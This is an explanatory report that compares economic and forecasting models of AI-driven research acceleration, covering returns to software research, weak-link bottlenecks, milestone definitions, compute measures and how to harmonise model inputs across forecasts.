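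All this software progress happened while computing power, which researchers use to test ideas, was growing quickly. If the growth in experiments drove much of the progress, the ratio overstates the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. Developers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment runs or stop unpromising experiments early. But Eth and Davidson concede that the most useful experiments may have to grow along with the best systems, in which case better software would not allow many more of them.

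The value of r also can't stay constant. It would be zero once software reached the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, because more research wouldn't help. Eth and Davidson think that limit is far off. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while by early 2025 developers were already training AI with close to 10^26. Closing that gap by matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a large gain. They add that the sooner AI automates its own research, the less likely r is to have already fallen below 1. On this argument, short timelines make a software intelligence explosion more likely.

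Several researchers, including Ord (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), dispute the r > 1 test itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* covers limits on how much research can happen in parallel.

### How large an explosion could be

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software capacity grows about 30-fold in a bit under a year before progress slows further. That is in the same range as their rough figure of 64-fold a year for recent AI progress from software and hardware together.

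Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much AI progress software alone could produce in a short period. Besides r, the model's inputs are how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the contribution from growing compute. Much of the evidence for the inputs is thin, and the percentages depend partly on the researchers' own guesses.

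The simple equation shows why r alone was not enough. At six doublings a year, three years of progress is 18 doublings and ten years is 60. Assume that the first doubling takes a month, no effort is wasted and r stays constant. Then 18 doublings fit into a year if r is 1.08, and 60 fit if r is 1.14. If the first doubling takes two months, the required values are 1.33 and 1.36. The required r depends heavily on the starting speed, but it is only slightly higher for a ten-year jump than for a three-year jump. With r constant, an explosion big enough for a three-year jump would therefore nearly always be big enough for a ten-year jump. The gap between 60 and 20 percent probably comes mostly from the limits on software, and from r falling as software approaches them.

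### Feedback through chips and the economy

Holding compute fixed is a useful simplification for studying software, but AI could also design better chips and help produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

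Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put the loops into one growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Each research sector has its own technology and its own version of the research equation. The sectors form what they call an innovation network, because research and automation in one raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, better chips run more AI software researchers, and better software provides more AI chip designers. In a second kind of feedback, higher economic output pays for more research and computing power, which raise output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

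A stripped-down version with only software and chips shows how this works. Suppose AI does all the research in both sectors and spending on chips stays constant. The AI workforce then grows at the combined growth rate of software efficiency and chip efficiency, g_S + g_H. For growth to be steady, each technology must grow at its own returns to research times that rate:

g_S = r_S (g_S + g_H) and g_H = r_H (g_S + g_H).

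Adding the two equations and dividing by g_S + g_H gives the threshold r_S + r_H = 1, above which growth accelerates. With r at 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, growth in either one alone would die out, but together they sum to 1.2, so growth accelerates.

If AI does only a share f of the tasks in each sector, and people keep doing the rest, the condition in this version becomes

f × (r_S + r_H) > 1.

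Historical returns to chip research are very high. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that r is about 5 for AI chips, meaning that the cost of computing power halved five times each time cumulative research spending doubled, though they warn that this estimate may be too high. If r is 5 for chips and 1.4 for software, AI would need to do only 16 percent of the research tasks.

The full model gives a similar figure. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth if the share is the same in every sector. They calculate this from the share of income that goes to labour, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in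 the production of final goods. The effect of automation also accelerates. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another five percentage points reaches the threshold for explosive growth.

In the paper's best-known result, a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. The simplified version of the model shows why that 5 percent can matter. Software feedback with an r of 0.8 would not sustain itself alone, but automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05.

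Davidson and colleagues note that just above the threshold, output might take many decades to diverge, so crossing it doesn't mean that an explosion is near. They also describe the result as "a statement about possibility", because the six-year simulation and the 13 percent threshold both leave out bottlenecks.

### Weak links

The innovation-network calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between tasks. At that value, enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Many economists think σ is below 1, so the tasks people still have to do hold back everything else. Charles Jones, whose research equation most of these models use, has helped develop this argument in several papers.

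Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the possible next phase of an automation process that began with steam power and electricity. Their model divides production into many tasks. Machines can do a share b of them, and people do the rest. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature that they revised in 2025, write it in a simplified form:

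Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. The machines are spread over the automated tasks and the workers over the remaining ones. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and as K grows without limit the machine term disappears. Output then approaches

L/(1−b)².

With half of all tasks automated, unlimited machines can raise output to at most four times what people would produce alone. Automating more tasks raises this limit, to 100 times at 90 percent automation and 10,000 times at 99 percent.

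Under the same formula, automation can continue while growth stays steady. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year and can do so indefinitely. Growth becomes explosive only if the fraction automated each year keeps increasing or machines take over the last human task.

A low σ undermines the 13 percent threshold. Suppose AI does 13 percent of tasks and a 1 percent increase in AI labour initially raises output by 0.13 percent. At σ = 1 the effect stays at 0.13 however many AI workers there are. At σ = 0.5, it falls to 0.07 once the AI workforce has doubled and to less than 0.002 once it is 100 times as large, if the list of automated tasks doesn't change. To keep the effect at 0.13, AI would have to do 17 percent of tasks by the time its workforce had doubled and 60 percent by the time it had grown 100-fold. (These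 figures come from the simplified formula above.)

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. They call the weakening effect "endogenous dampening" and show that sufficiently fast automation of new tasks can offset it. The dispute therefore depends on how low σ is and how quickly AI takes over new tasks as its numbers grow. The two sides can disagree even if they assume the same returns to research, which settle the question when software is considered alone.

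#### Evidence from past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calibrate a weak-link model to US economic history. They estimate that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. At a gap of 3 points, a task that a machine took over 20 years ago would be about 80 percent more productive today than if a person still did it. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Princeton, reports that automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

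The numbers are preliminary. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced an abstract that compared capital productivity with labour and general productivity combined and gave a gap of at least 5 points. In the January slides for the paper, Jones and Tonetti say their growth accounting depends on the assumption that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

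Software shows how much weak links can limit output. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and with σ at 0.5, an infinite amount of it would raise output by only about 2 percent, because every other task would stay as it was. But that calculation leaves out the possibility that better software lets AI do tasks that people do now, which is what the research-feedback models are about. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against expecting much from more software of the existing kind, but only weak evidence that software able to replace a scientist would add little.

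Jones and Tonetti run their model forward under different assumptions about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an estimate from their paper that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the pace of Moore's law spreads to everything AI does, and growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The 4 percent is a cumulative gain, equivalent to adding less than a third of a percentage point to growth each year from 2026, while the 13 percent is growth in a single year.

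Even so, the scenarios differ widely within a single model, so weak links alone don't imply slow growth. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mostly because they believe automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for, which is a disagreement about inputs. Timing matters so much because, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links have been automated. A forecaster with the right model could therefore be decades off about when growth accelerates if they misjudge when the last few tasks will be automated.

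### One-off gains, faster growth and explosions

Trammell and Korinek write many growth models in a common notation, so readers can see which assumption produces which result. The table combines their results with the task model.

| What AI automates | Deciding assumption | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of production tasks | σ below 1 | One-off gain, up to a ceiling |
| Research only | r below 1, constant population | A burst that fades |
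| Research only | r below 1, growing population | Faster steady growth |
| Research only | r above 1 | Infinite output by a finite date |
| Research only | More researchers stop helping beyond some point | Growth rises to a fixed maximum at most |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, no scarce resource | Growth rate rises without limit |
| All production | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Much faster steady growth |
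| Research and production | Resources keep only a small share of income | Infinite output by a finite date in most cases |

Here r refers to technology in the whole economy and is much lower than it is for software. Trammell and Korinek cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about one third. At that value, automating research while people still do production raises the steady growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows at 1 percent. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who allow for a fall in average ability as more people become researchers, estimate r at about three fifths, which is still below 1.

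The move to that faster steady growth could still be dramatic. If AI software became as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, according to Trammell and Korinek. That is about the number of human researchers worldwide, and the capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. Research could therefore surge before the need for human workers elsewhere slowed it down.

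Capital can strengthen the feedback even when r is low. If output is A × K^α for a fixed population, and research uses capital, then better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new capital, and the capital does more research. Trammell and Korinek show that growth becomes explosive when

λ/(1−α) > β,

if capital fully replaces labour in research. Rearranged, this is r > 1 − α, where α is capital's share of income. With r at one third, capital's share would have to exceed two thirds. It is about one third now, so automating research alone would not be enough on these numbers, but automating a good part of production as well could be.

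Automating all production would greatly increase economic growth even if research did not change. Machines could then build more machines, so a slowly growing workforce would no longer limit output. If natural resources take 5 percent of income and the rest goes to machines, the economy's steady growth rate is 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. With technology improving at 1 percent a year, economic growth would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent a year.

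Some of the objections Trammell and Korinek review concern quantities that few models of AI progress include. Research may need information that only economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. If so, once AI does the research, progress would depend on the size of the economy, and doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips would eventually achieve little. The substitution R = C × A would then be wrong, however high r was for software in the past. Companies might also choose not to pursue explosive growth. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it, and if better ones arrive faster and faster, that period shrinks towards zero.

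The papers also use "explosive" differently. Davidson and colleagues apply it to any growth faster than exponential, while Trammell and Korinek distinguish growth that reaches infinity by a finite date from growth whose rate keeps rising without doing so. The second kind is explosive only under the broader definition.

### Dates and conditions

Of the models above, only Jones and Tonetti's produces a path through calendar time. The others require the user to specify when automation arrives. GATE also produces such a path, so it is the more natural model to compare with Jones and Tonetti's on GDP forecasts.

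| Model | Result | What to compare it on |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | A condition, r > 1 | The value of r at full automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | Size and speed of a software explosion, counted from full automation | Years of progress compressed into one |
| Innovation network | A condition on automated shares, and a time to singularity once AI has automated them | Threshold shares, or growth after automation |
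| Aghion, Jones and Jones | A condition on the pace of automation | Output for a given share of automated tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output by calendar year | GDP paths |
| Trammell and Korinek | A list of conditions for each kind of growth | Which kind of growth follows from given assumptions |

The six-year simulation gives a date for the singularity only if someone supplies the year in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of other tasks. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will make human AI researchers unnecessary during 2027. Using that year would put the singularity by about 2033, while using 2045 would give 2051 from the same equations. Comparing either date with Jones and Tonetti's path for 2040 would mix a disagreement about when automation arrives with a disagreement about σ. It would also compare a model that takes the pace of automation as given with one that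 calculates it.

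## Matching the milestones and the inputs

Comparing these models requires first choosing which events to forecast and which inputs the models should share. Most of this work is routine, but a loosely defined event can shift a forecast date by decades, and a number that measures something other than the model's intended input can shift it by years.

### How far a definition can move a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast was 2047. The median was 2116 among the 774 who forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better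 and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey answers for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. The same group's surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than 60 years. By comparison, Cotra's original median and GATE's are about 16 years apart.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Respondents to the occupations question had also just forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made them think harder about difficult cases. Some may have thought of physical work only because the question said "occupation", or may have forecast when employers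 would actually adopt the machines.

Both questions were about feasibility and excluded adoption, so their wording rules out that last reading. Yet Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can read a condition into a definition that excludes it, a comparison of models needs its conditions written out in full.

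No fixed correction would convert one of the survey's dates into the other, because the gap between them varies with the probability. At a 10 percent chance, the dates were 2027 and 2037, only a decade apart. The form of the question also affected the estimates. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

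### The milestones each model can date

A usable milestone definition specifies which tasks count, how well and how cheaply AI must do them, and whether AI must already be doing them or only be capable of it. Davidson's AGI must match a human professional at cognitive tasks, while the machines in the survey must beat people on both quality and cost.

The table lists the most common milestones. The last column gives the assumption needed to get a date for a milestone from a model that doesn't include it.

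| Milestone | Models that report it | What other models would need |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Model | Full Takeoff Model: the share of research tasks AI can do once it has replaced the coders |
| Full automation of AI research | AI Futures Model, as SAR; Full Takeoff Model, as 100 percent of research tasks | GATE: the point on its economy-wide task scale at which AI can do all AI research. Eth and Davidson: a start date, since their model begins here |
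| 20 and 100 percent of tasks in the economy | Full Takeoff Model, for cognitive tasks; GATE, for labour tasks | AI Futures Model: a rule that turns research ability into ability at other work |
| Full automation of labour | GATE | Full Takeoff Model and AI Futures Model: a date for physical work |
| 30 percent yearly growth in output | GATE; Jones and Tonetti, if their path gets that high | AI Futures Model: the speed of adoption and σ for the whole economy. Innovation network: the year in which automation happens |

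These added assumptions can matter as much as the model. Suppose that doing all research tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them, that the requirements in between are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and that effective compute grows fivefold a year. AC then arrives 2.9 years before full automation if it corresponds to 60 percent of research tasks, and 1.4 years before if it corresponds to 80 percent. Nothing in the Full Takeoff Model favours either share, so the organisers should publish a converted date as a range and keep it separate from dates that come directly from a model.

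Milestones with similar names can also differ. The AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. AC only has to produce as much on its own as today's human coders would without AI. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the median date for AC was late 2030, and the date for the superhuman coder was December 2031. The first date is the median of many simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the second comes from a single run with every input at its median. These methods can give different dates, so part of the gap of about a year may come from the method. A comparison should use the same method throughout.

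#### Nearly full automation

METR's simpler model forecasts 99 percent automation of AI research, in about 2032. Whether that date belongs in the row for full automation depends on σ. In Tadepalli's equations, people who concentrate on the last 1 percent of tasks limit total research to

0.01^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could do alone, however much AI labour there is. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 this limit is about 130,000, far above the 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output that METR projects by 2035. For METR's purposes, 99 percent would then be nearly the same as full automation. At a σ of 0.2 the limit is about 300, and the last 1 percent would already be holding research back.

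Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation. The human share of tasks shrinks as a power of the technology level, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent automation takes the same proportional improvement in technology as going from 90 to 99 percent. If the organisers ask only for the date of full automation, they will have none to record for this model, even though it may predict very fast progress.

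#### Models that never arrive

A model that doesn't reach a milestone should still have an entry. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year in 2040, so its entry for 30 percent growth would be "not by 2040". If the organisers leave such cells blank and average the rest, the average covers only the models that predict rapid growth. Likewise, a model's median has to count simulations in which the event never happens.

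The growth figures also need a common definition of output. GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. If that growth is about one percentage point a year, the omission hardly matters when the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, but at 3 percent the missing point would be a third of total growth.

### Raw output under one policy assumption

Each group should submit what its model produced before anyone adjusted it. The adjustments can be large, especially in the tails of the forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved the model's median for AC by only about a year and a half, but moved its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Adjustments can also depend on information that other groups don't have. When Kokotajlo published forecasts in December 2025, he mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. Nobody could enter that information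 into GATE to see what difference it made. The adjusted forecasts are still worth collecting, in a separate column with the reasons for each adjustment.

Comparing the raw outputs also requires a common assumption about policy. A good choice is to assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, because few of the models represent regulation or voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption in 2026. Before then, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, so its older dates may not rest on the same assumption as its newer ones.

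Defining a milestone as "technically feasible" leaves open how much money goes into AI. GATE's planner invests less than the economy could afford, while users of the Full Takeoff Model set spending themselves. The organisers therefore need to stipulate that nobody restricts AI development, and to specify whether all models use a shared spending series or each determines investment in its own way.

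### Given, derived or absent

A quantity can be an input to one model and an output of another. In the table, "given" means the user supplies the quantity, "derived" means the model calculates it, and "absent" means the model does not include it.

| Input | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of physical compute | Derived from given spending and from chip research | Derived from the planner's investment | Given | Given, as zero |
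| Software progress | Derived | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| Researcher numbers | Absent; uses research spending | Absent; uses research spending | Given | Given, as a constant |
| Returns to research (r) | Given | Given | Partly given; improving research taste adds to the returns | Given, as separate returns for efficiency and capability |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Given, about 0.67 | Given | Given, for coding labour and experiment compute | Given, 0.61 |
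| Training requirement | Given | Given | Derived from time horizons, uplift and revenue | Absent |
| Present uplift | Derived from the tasks AI can do | Absent | Given, for coding | Derived from the tasks AI can do |

If an input is given, the organisers check that its meaning and units match those of the shared value, then replace the model's default with that value. They should also repeat the run with slightly different values. Epoch AI recommends this check for GATE because the software that searches for the planner's best path can fail for some settings and produce odd results. A comparison will often use settings that a model's builders didn't test, so an odd result may be a numerical error rather than a real difference between models.

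When the inputs are probability distributions, the organisers also have to share the correlations between them. The AI Futures Project assumes that in simulations where AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. Partly for this reason, b, the ratio behind the taste-only singularity, is below 0.7 in 35 percent of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. A model that used the same distributions but sampled each one independently could miss this link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

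When a model calculates a quantity rather than taking it as an input, as GATE does with compute, it is better to adjust the inputs behind it until the model reproduces the quantity's recent level and growth, then let the model run and record the path as an output. Forcing GATE's compute to follow a fixed growth rate cuts the link between automation and investment, which is one of the main things the model was built to study. An extra run with the path fixed can help with diagnosis, but the organisers should label it as a changed model.

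When a model lacks an input, the organisers can either switch off that input in the other models or accept a structural difference. For example, Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed. The AI Futures Model can do the same from any chosen year, because its user supplies the compute series, but GATE would need a new constraint on the planner. If adding one is too much work, the organisers can still run GATE and Tadepalli, but compute growth will account for part of the difference in their results.

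After simplifying the AI Futures Model, METR concluded that the two most important uncertainties for timelines are how to measure algorithmic progress and how the share of real tasks that AI can automate relates to effective compute. Matching milestones and inputs takes time, and METR's conclusion suggests starting with these two.

### Which compute?

"Compute" can mean the training compute that produces a new AI system, the experiment compute that tests research ideas, or the inference compute that runs existing systems. The Full Takeoff Model's requirement is for training compute. The AI Futures Model separates training and experiment compute, and GATE's planner divides compute between training and inference. Tadepalli counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and warns that the model therefore can't show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent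 an explosion.

In Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the growth rate of "compute" depends heavily on what the word refers to. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. The difference arises largely because newer chips are better at running AI models than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

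These figures can all be right, but a careless user could enter any of them as "compute growth". Without software improvements, a 10,000-fold increase takes ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth and six years at 4.6-fold.

The rates also constrain each other. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. A run that starts at 1 percent of the supply would need all of it in under seven years. A series that begins with fivefold growth therefore has to slow down at some point, and every model should use the same slowdown.

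Most of these figures cover the whole world, but timeline models usually follow a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025 about half of it went to research and development, down from a higher share in 2024, and half went to serving users. If the 2024 research share was 60 percent (an illustrative figure), compute for research and development grew 3.3-fold in 2025, while total compute grew fourfold.

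Even the research half mixes different uses. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Running AI researchers, the only use Tadepalli counts, is inference but would probably fall in this half too. A shared compute series should therefore give yearly amounts for one leading developer, with separate lines for training, experiments, running AI researchers and serving customers.

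A comparison should track spending separately from physical compute, because a dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates the annual growth of spending on compute at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These rates suit the Full Takeoff Model's spending input, but entering them as physical compute in the AI Futures Model would understate compute growth.

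### Inputs that depend on each other

The values for software progress, researcher numbers and r must be consistent. For example, the r of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing efficiency growth of 28 percent a year by growth in research effort of 7 percent a year. If the organisers switch to a researcher series that grows by 14 percent a year but keep r at 4, the model implies that efficiency has been growing by 56 percent a year, twice the measured rate. They would have to lower r to 2 to match the measured rate.

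So the organisers should agree on the historical series first and estimate r from them. Software progress will be hard to agree on, since estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli. Prices would be a worse measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those falls include the effect of cheaper hardware, so a forecasting model that already accounts for improving chips would count the same gains twice.

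The training requirement depends on which year's algorithms it assumes. Davidson's 10^36 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020, while the AI Futures Model measures effective compute against present-day training methods. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold improvement from 2019 to 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 275-fold over the six years from 2020. At that rate, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to about 4 × 10^33 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. Entering the original figure unchanged into a model with a 2026 base year delays the predicted arrival of AGI by three and a half years if effective compute grows fivefold a year. The conversion is rough because the 700-fold figure is for matching GPT-2, a much easier target than AGI.

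Uplift figures need to be labeled with the work that AI speeds up. The 32-fold speed-up at AC in the AI Futures Model applies only to coding. The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived for November 2026 describes overall AI progress, so entering it as coding uplift would understate the coders' productivity.

For σ, the organisers have to specify which inputs replace each other and whether people can move between tasks. If σ is two thirds and unlimited AI labour does half of all research tasks, research rises to at most four times its original level when people stay on the tasks they already had. The limit is eight times if the people whose tasks AI took over move to the remaining half, as Tadepalli assumes. Two models could therefore use the same σ and the same share of automated tasks and still differ by a factor of two.

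### The trap in r

Eth and Davidson define r as λ/β. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A when compute is fixed and AI does all the research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 under the first definition and 1.1 under the second.

The mistake is easy to miss because progress accelerates when r is above 1 under both definitions. A user who confuses them will correctly predict whether there is an explosion but get its speed wrong. For example, taking Ord's 1.1 as λ/β while keeping λ at 0.6 raises β to about 0.545, and the time from the start of the first doubling to the singularity increases from about 15 to about 27 times the length of that doubling.

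Two models with the same λ/β can still differ in speed, because each doubling takes q = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, and q depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. If the first doubling takes time T and q is less than 1, all the doublings together take T/(1−q).

| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last (q) | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
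| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.933 | About 15T |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.966 | About 29T |

If the first doubling takes two months, the singularity comes after 2.5 years in the first case and 4.9 years in the second, although r is 1.2 in both. The paths separate well before the singularity. After 12T, or two years in this example, software efficiency has doubled 23 times in the first case and 15 times in the second, a difference of more than 200-fold.

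Sharing Ord's exponent would work better in this special case, because the exponent and T together determine the whole path. It stops working once compute grows, because the same exponent can go with different responses to compute. For example, the exponent is 1.1 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Doubling compute makes software progress 2^λ times as fast, which is about 1.5 times in the first case and 1.2 times in the second.

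Forecasters tend to share the ratio λ/β because they can measure it from past growth in software and research effort. Those data don't give λ or β separately, and Tadepalli runs into the same limit when calibrating the returns. To harmonise speed, the organisers need to fix λ, β and the length of the first doubling. The value of λ has to come from other evidence, such as how much each researcher's progress slows when more people work in parallel. Without such evidence, the organisers can run every model with several values of λ at the same r and report the spread.

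Other versions of r need conversion too. Tadepalli's efficiency return is λη/β, where η is the percentage rise in AI research per unit of compute when the technology level rises by 1 percent. The efficiency return equals λ/β only if the model measures technology by AI research per unit of compute. Tadepalli has a separate return for capability. Eth and Davidson raised their estimates of r to allow for new abilities, so using their adjusted figure as Tadepalli's efficiency return would count gains in capability twice. The AI Futures Project's b describes successive doublings of how much AI speeds up software research, while the q in the table describes doublings of software efficiency, so a b of 0.93 and a q of 0.93 can describe takeoffs of different speeds.

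## Changing the inputs and keeping the model

The simplest way to find out how much an input matters is to change it and rerun the model. Because the equations stay the same, the whole change in the result comes from the new input. Forecasters have done this with the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, and economists have done it with a formula for productivity growth.

### The Full Takeoff Model with newer data

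With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted full automation in about 2040. Full automation here means AI able to do every task people did in 2020 at a competitive cost, given up to a year to build the necessary tools. In early 2025 one forecaster reran the model with two changes.

The first change was faster growth in effective compute. In Davidson's settings, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's newer data, training computation grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, which together make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year.

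The second change cut the training requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, counted with the algorithms of 2022. Instead of starting from the brain, the forecaster started from what AI could already do. The new figure can be roughly reconstructed like this:

1. The best AI systems of late 2024 had an effective training compute of about 10^27 FLOP and could perhaps automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.
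2. Davidson's settings put two orders of magnitude between 1 and 20 percent automation, and four more between 20 and 100 percent.
3. If every doubling of the automated share up to 20 percent takes the same increase in compute, 2.5 percent is 0.6 orders of magnitude above 1 percent. That leaves 5.4 to go.
4. Multiplying 10^27 by 10^5.4 gives about 2.5 × 10^32.

The forecaster guessed 2.5 percent, informed by tests in which AI matched human researchers on tasks of a few hours, and thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was plausible. By the same steps, 1 percent gives a requirement of 10^33 and 10 percent gives 3 × 10^31. At 12-fold annual growth, those requirements are only about 1.4 years apart.

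The forecaster reported results for each change separately and for both together:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Together they bring it forward by eleven years rather than thirteen, because a lower requirement saves less time when compute is growing quickly. This makes it hard to say how much each change contributed, since faster growth accounts for about five years if it is applied first and about three if it is applied second. The forecaster credited faster growth with about half of the total shift, which fits applying it first but not second.

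#### The arithmetic of faster growth

The formula for the wait in biological anchors also gives the time it takes to cross a gap of seven orders of magnitude at each growth rate:

7 / log₁₀ 2.5 = 17.6 years

7 / log₁₀ 12 = 6.5 years

The gap of seven reproduces the model's original date, since 17.6 years from its starting year of 2022 is about 2040, but it isn't a setting in the model. The calculation also ignores any help that AI gives to research. It still shows that the growth rate matters a lot, though less than proportionally. Twelve-fold growth is nearly five times 2.5-fold growth, but the wait shrinks only by a factor of 2.7, because it depends on the logarithm of the growth rate.

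By this arithmetic, faster growth alone should move the date to 2028 or 2029. In the model, it moved the date only to late 2034, and the date reached late 2028 only when the requirement was lowered as well. One likely reason is that the model caps training at 10 percent of the available compute. Training's share of compute grew about 1.5-fold a year in the original settings and 2.5-fold in the rerun, so it reached the cap sooner in the rerun, and physical compute grew much more slowly after that. The forecaster also chose conservative settings when entering the new data.

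#### Three cases

The headline result of the rerun, full automation in about 2030, is an average of three cases.

| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that AI of 2024 could automate | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1 to 100 percent automation | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Growth of physical compute | Slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year | Slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year | No slowdown |
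| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold a year | About 3-fold a year | No slowdown |
| Full automation | 2035 | 2027–2028 | 2026 |

The aggressive case had AI able to do every task by the end of 2026, which was too early. The conservative case amounts to a scenario in which deep learning stalls and each leading company spends at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware.

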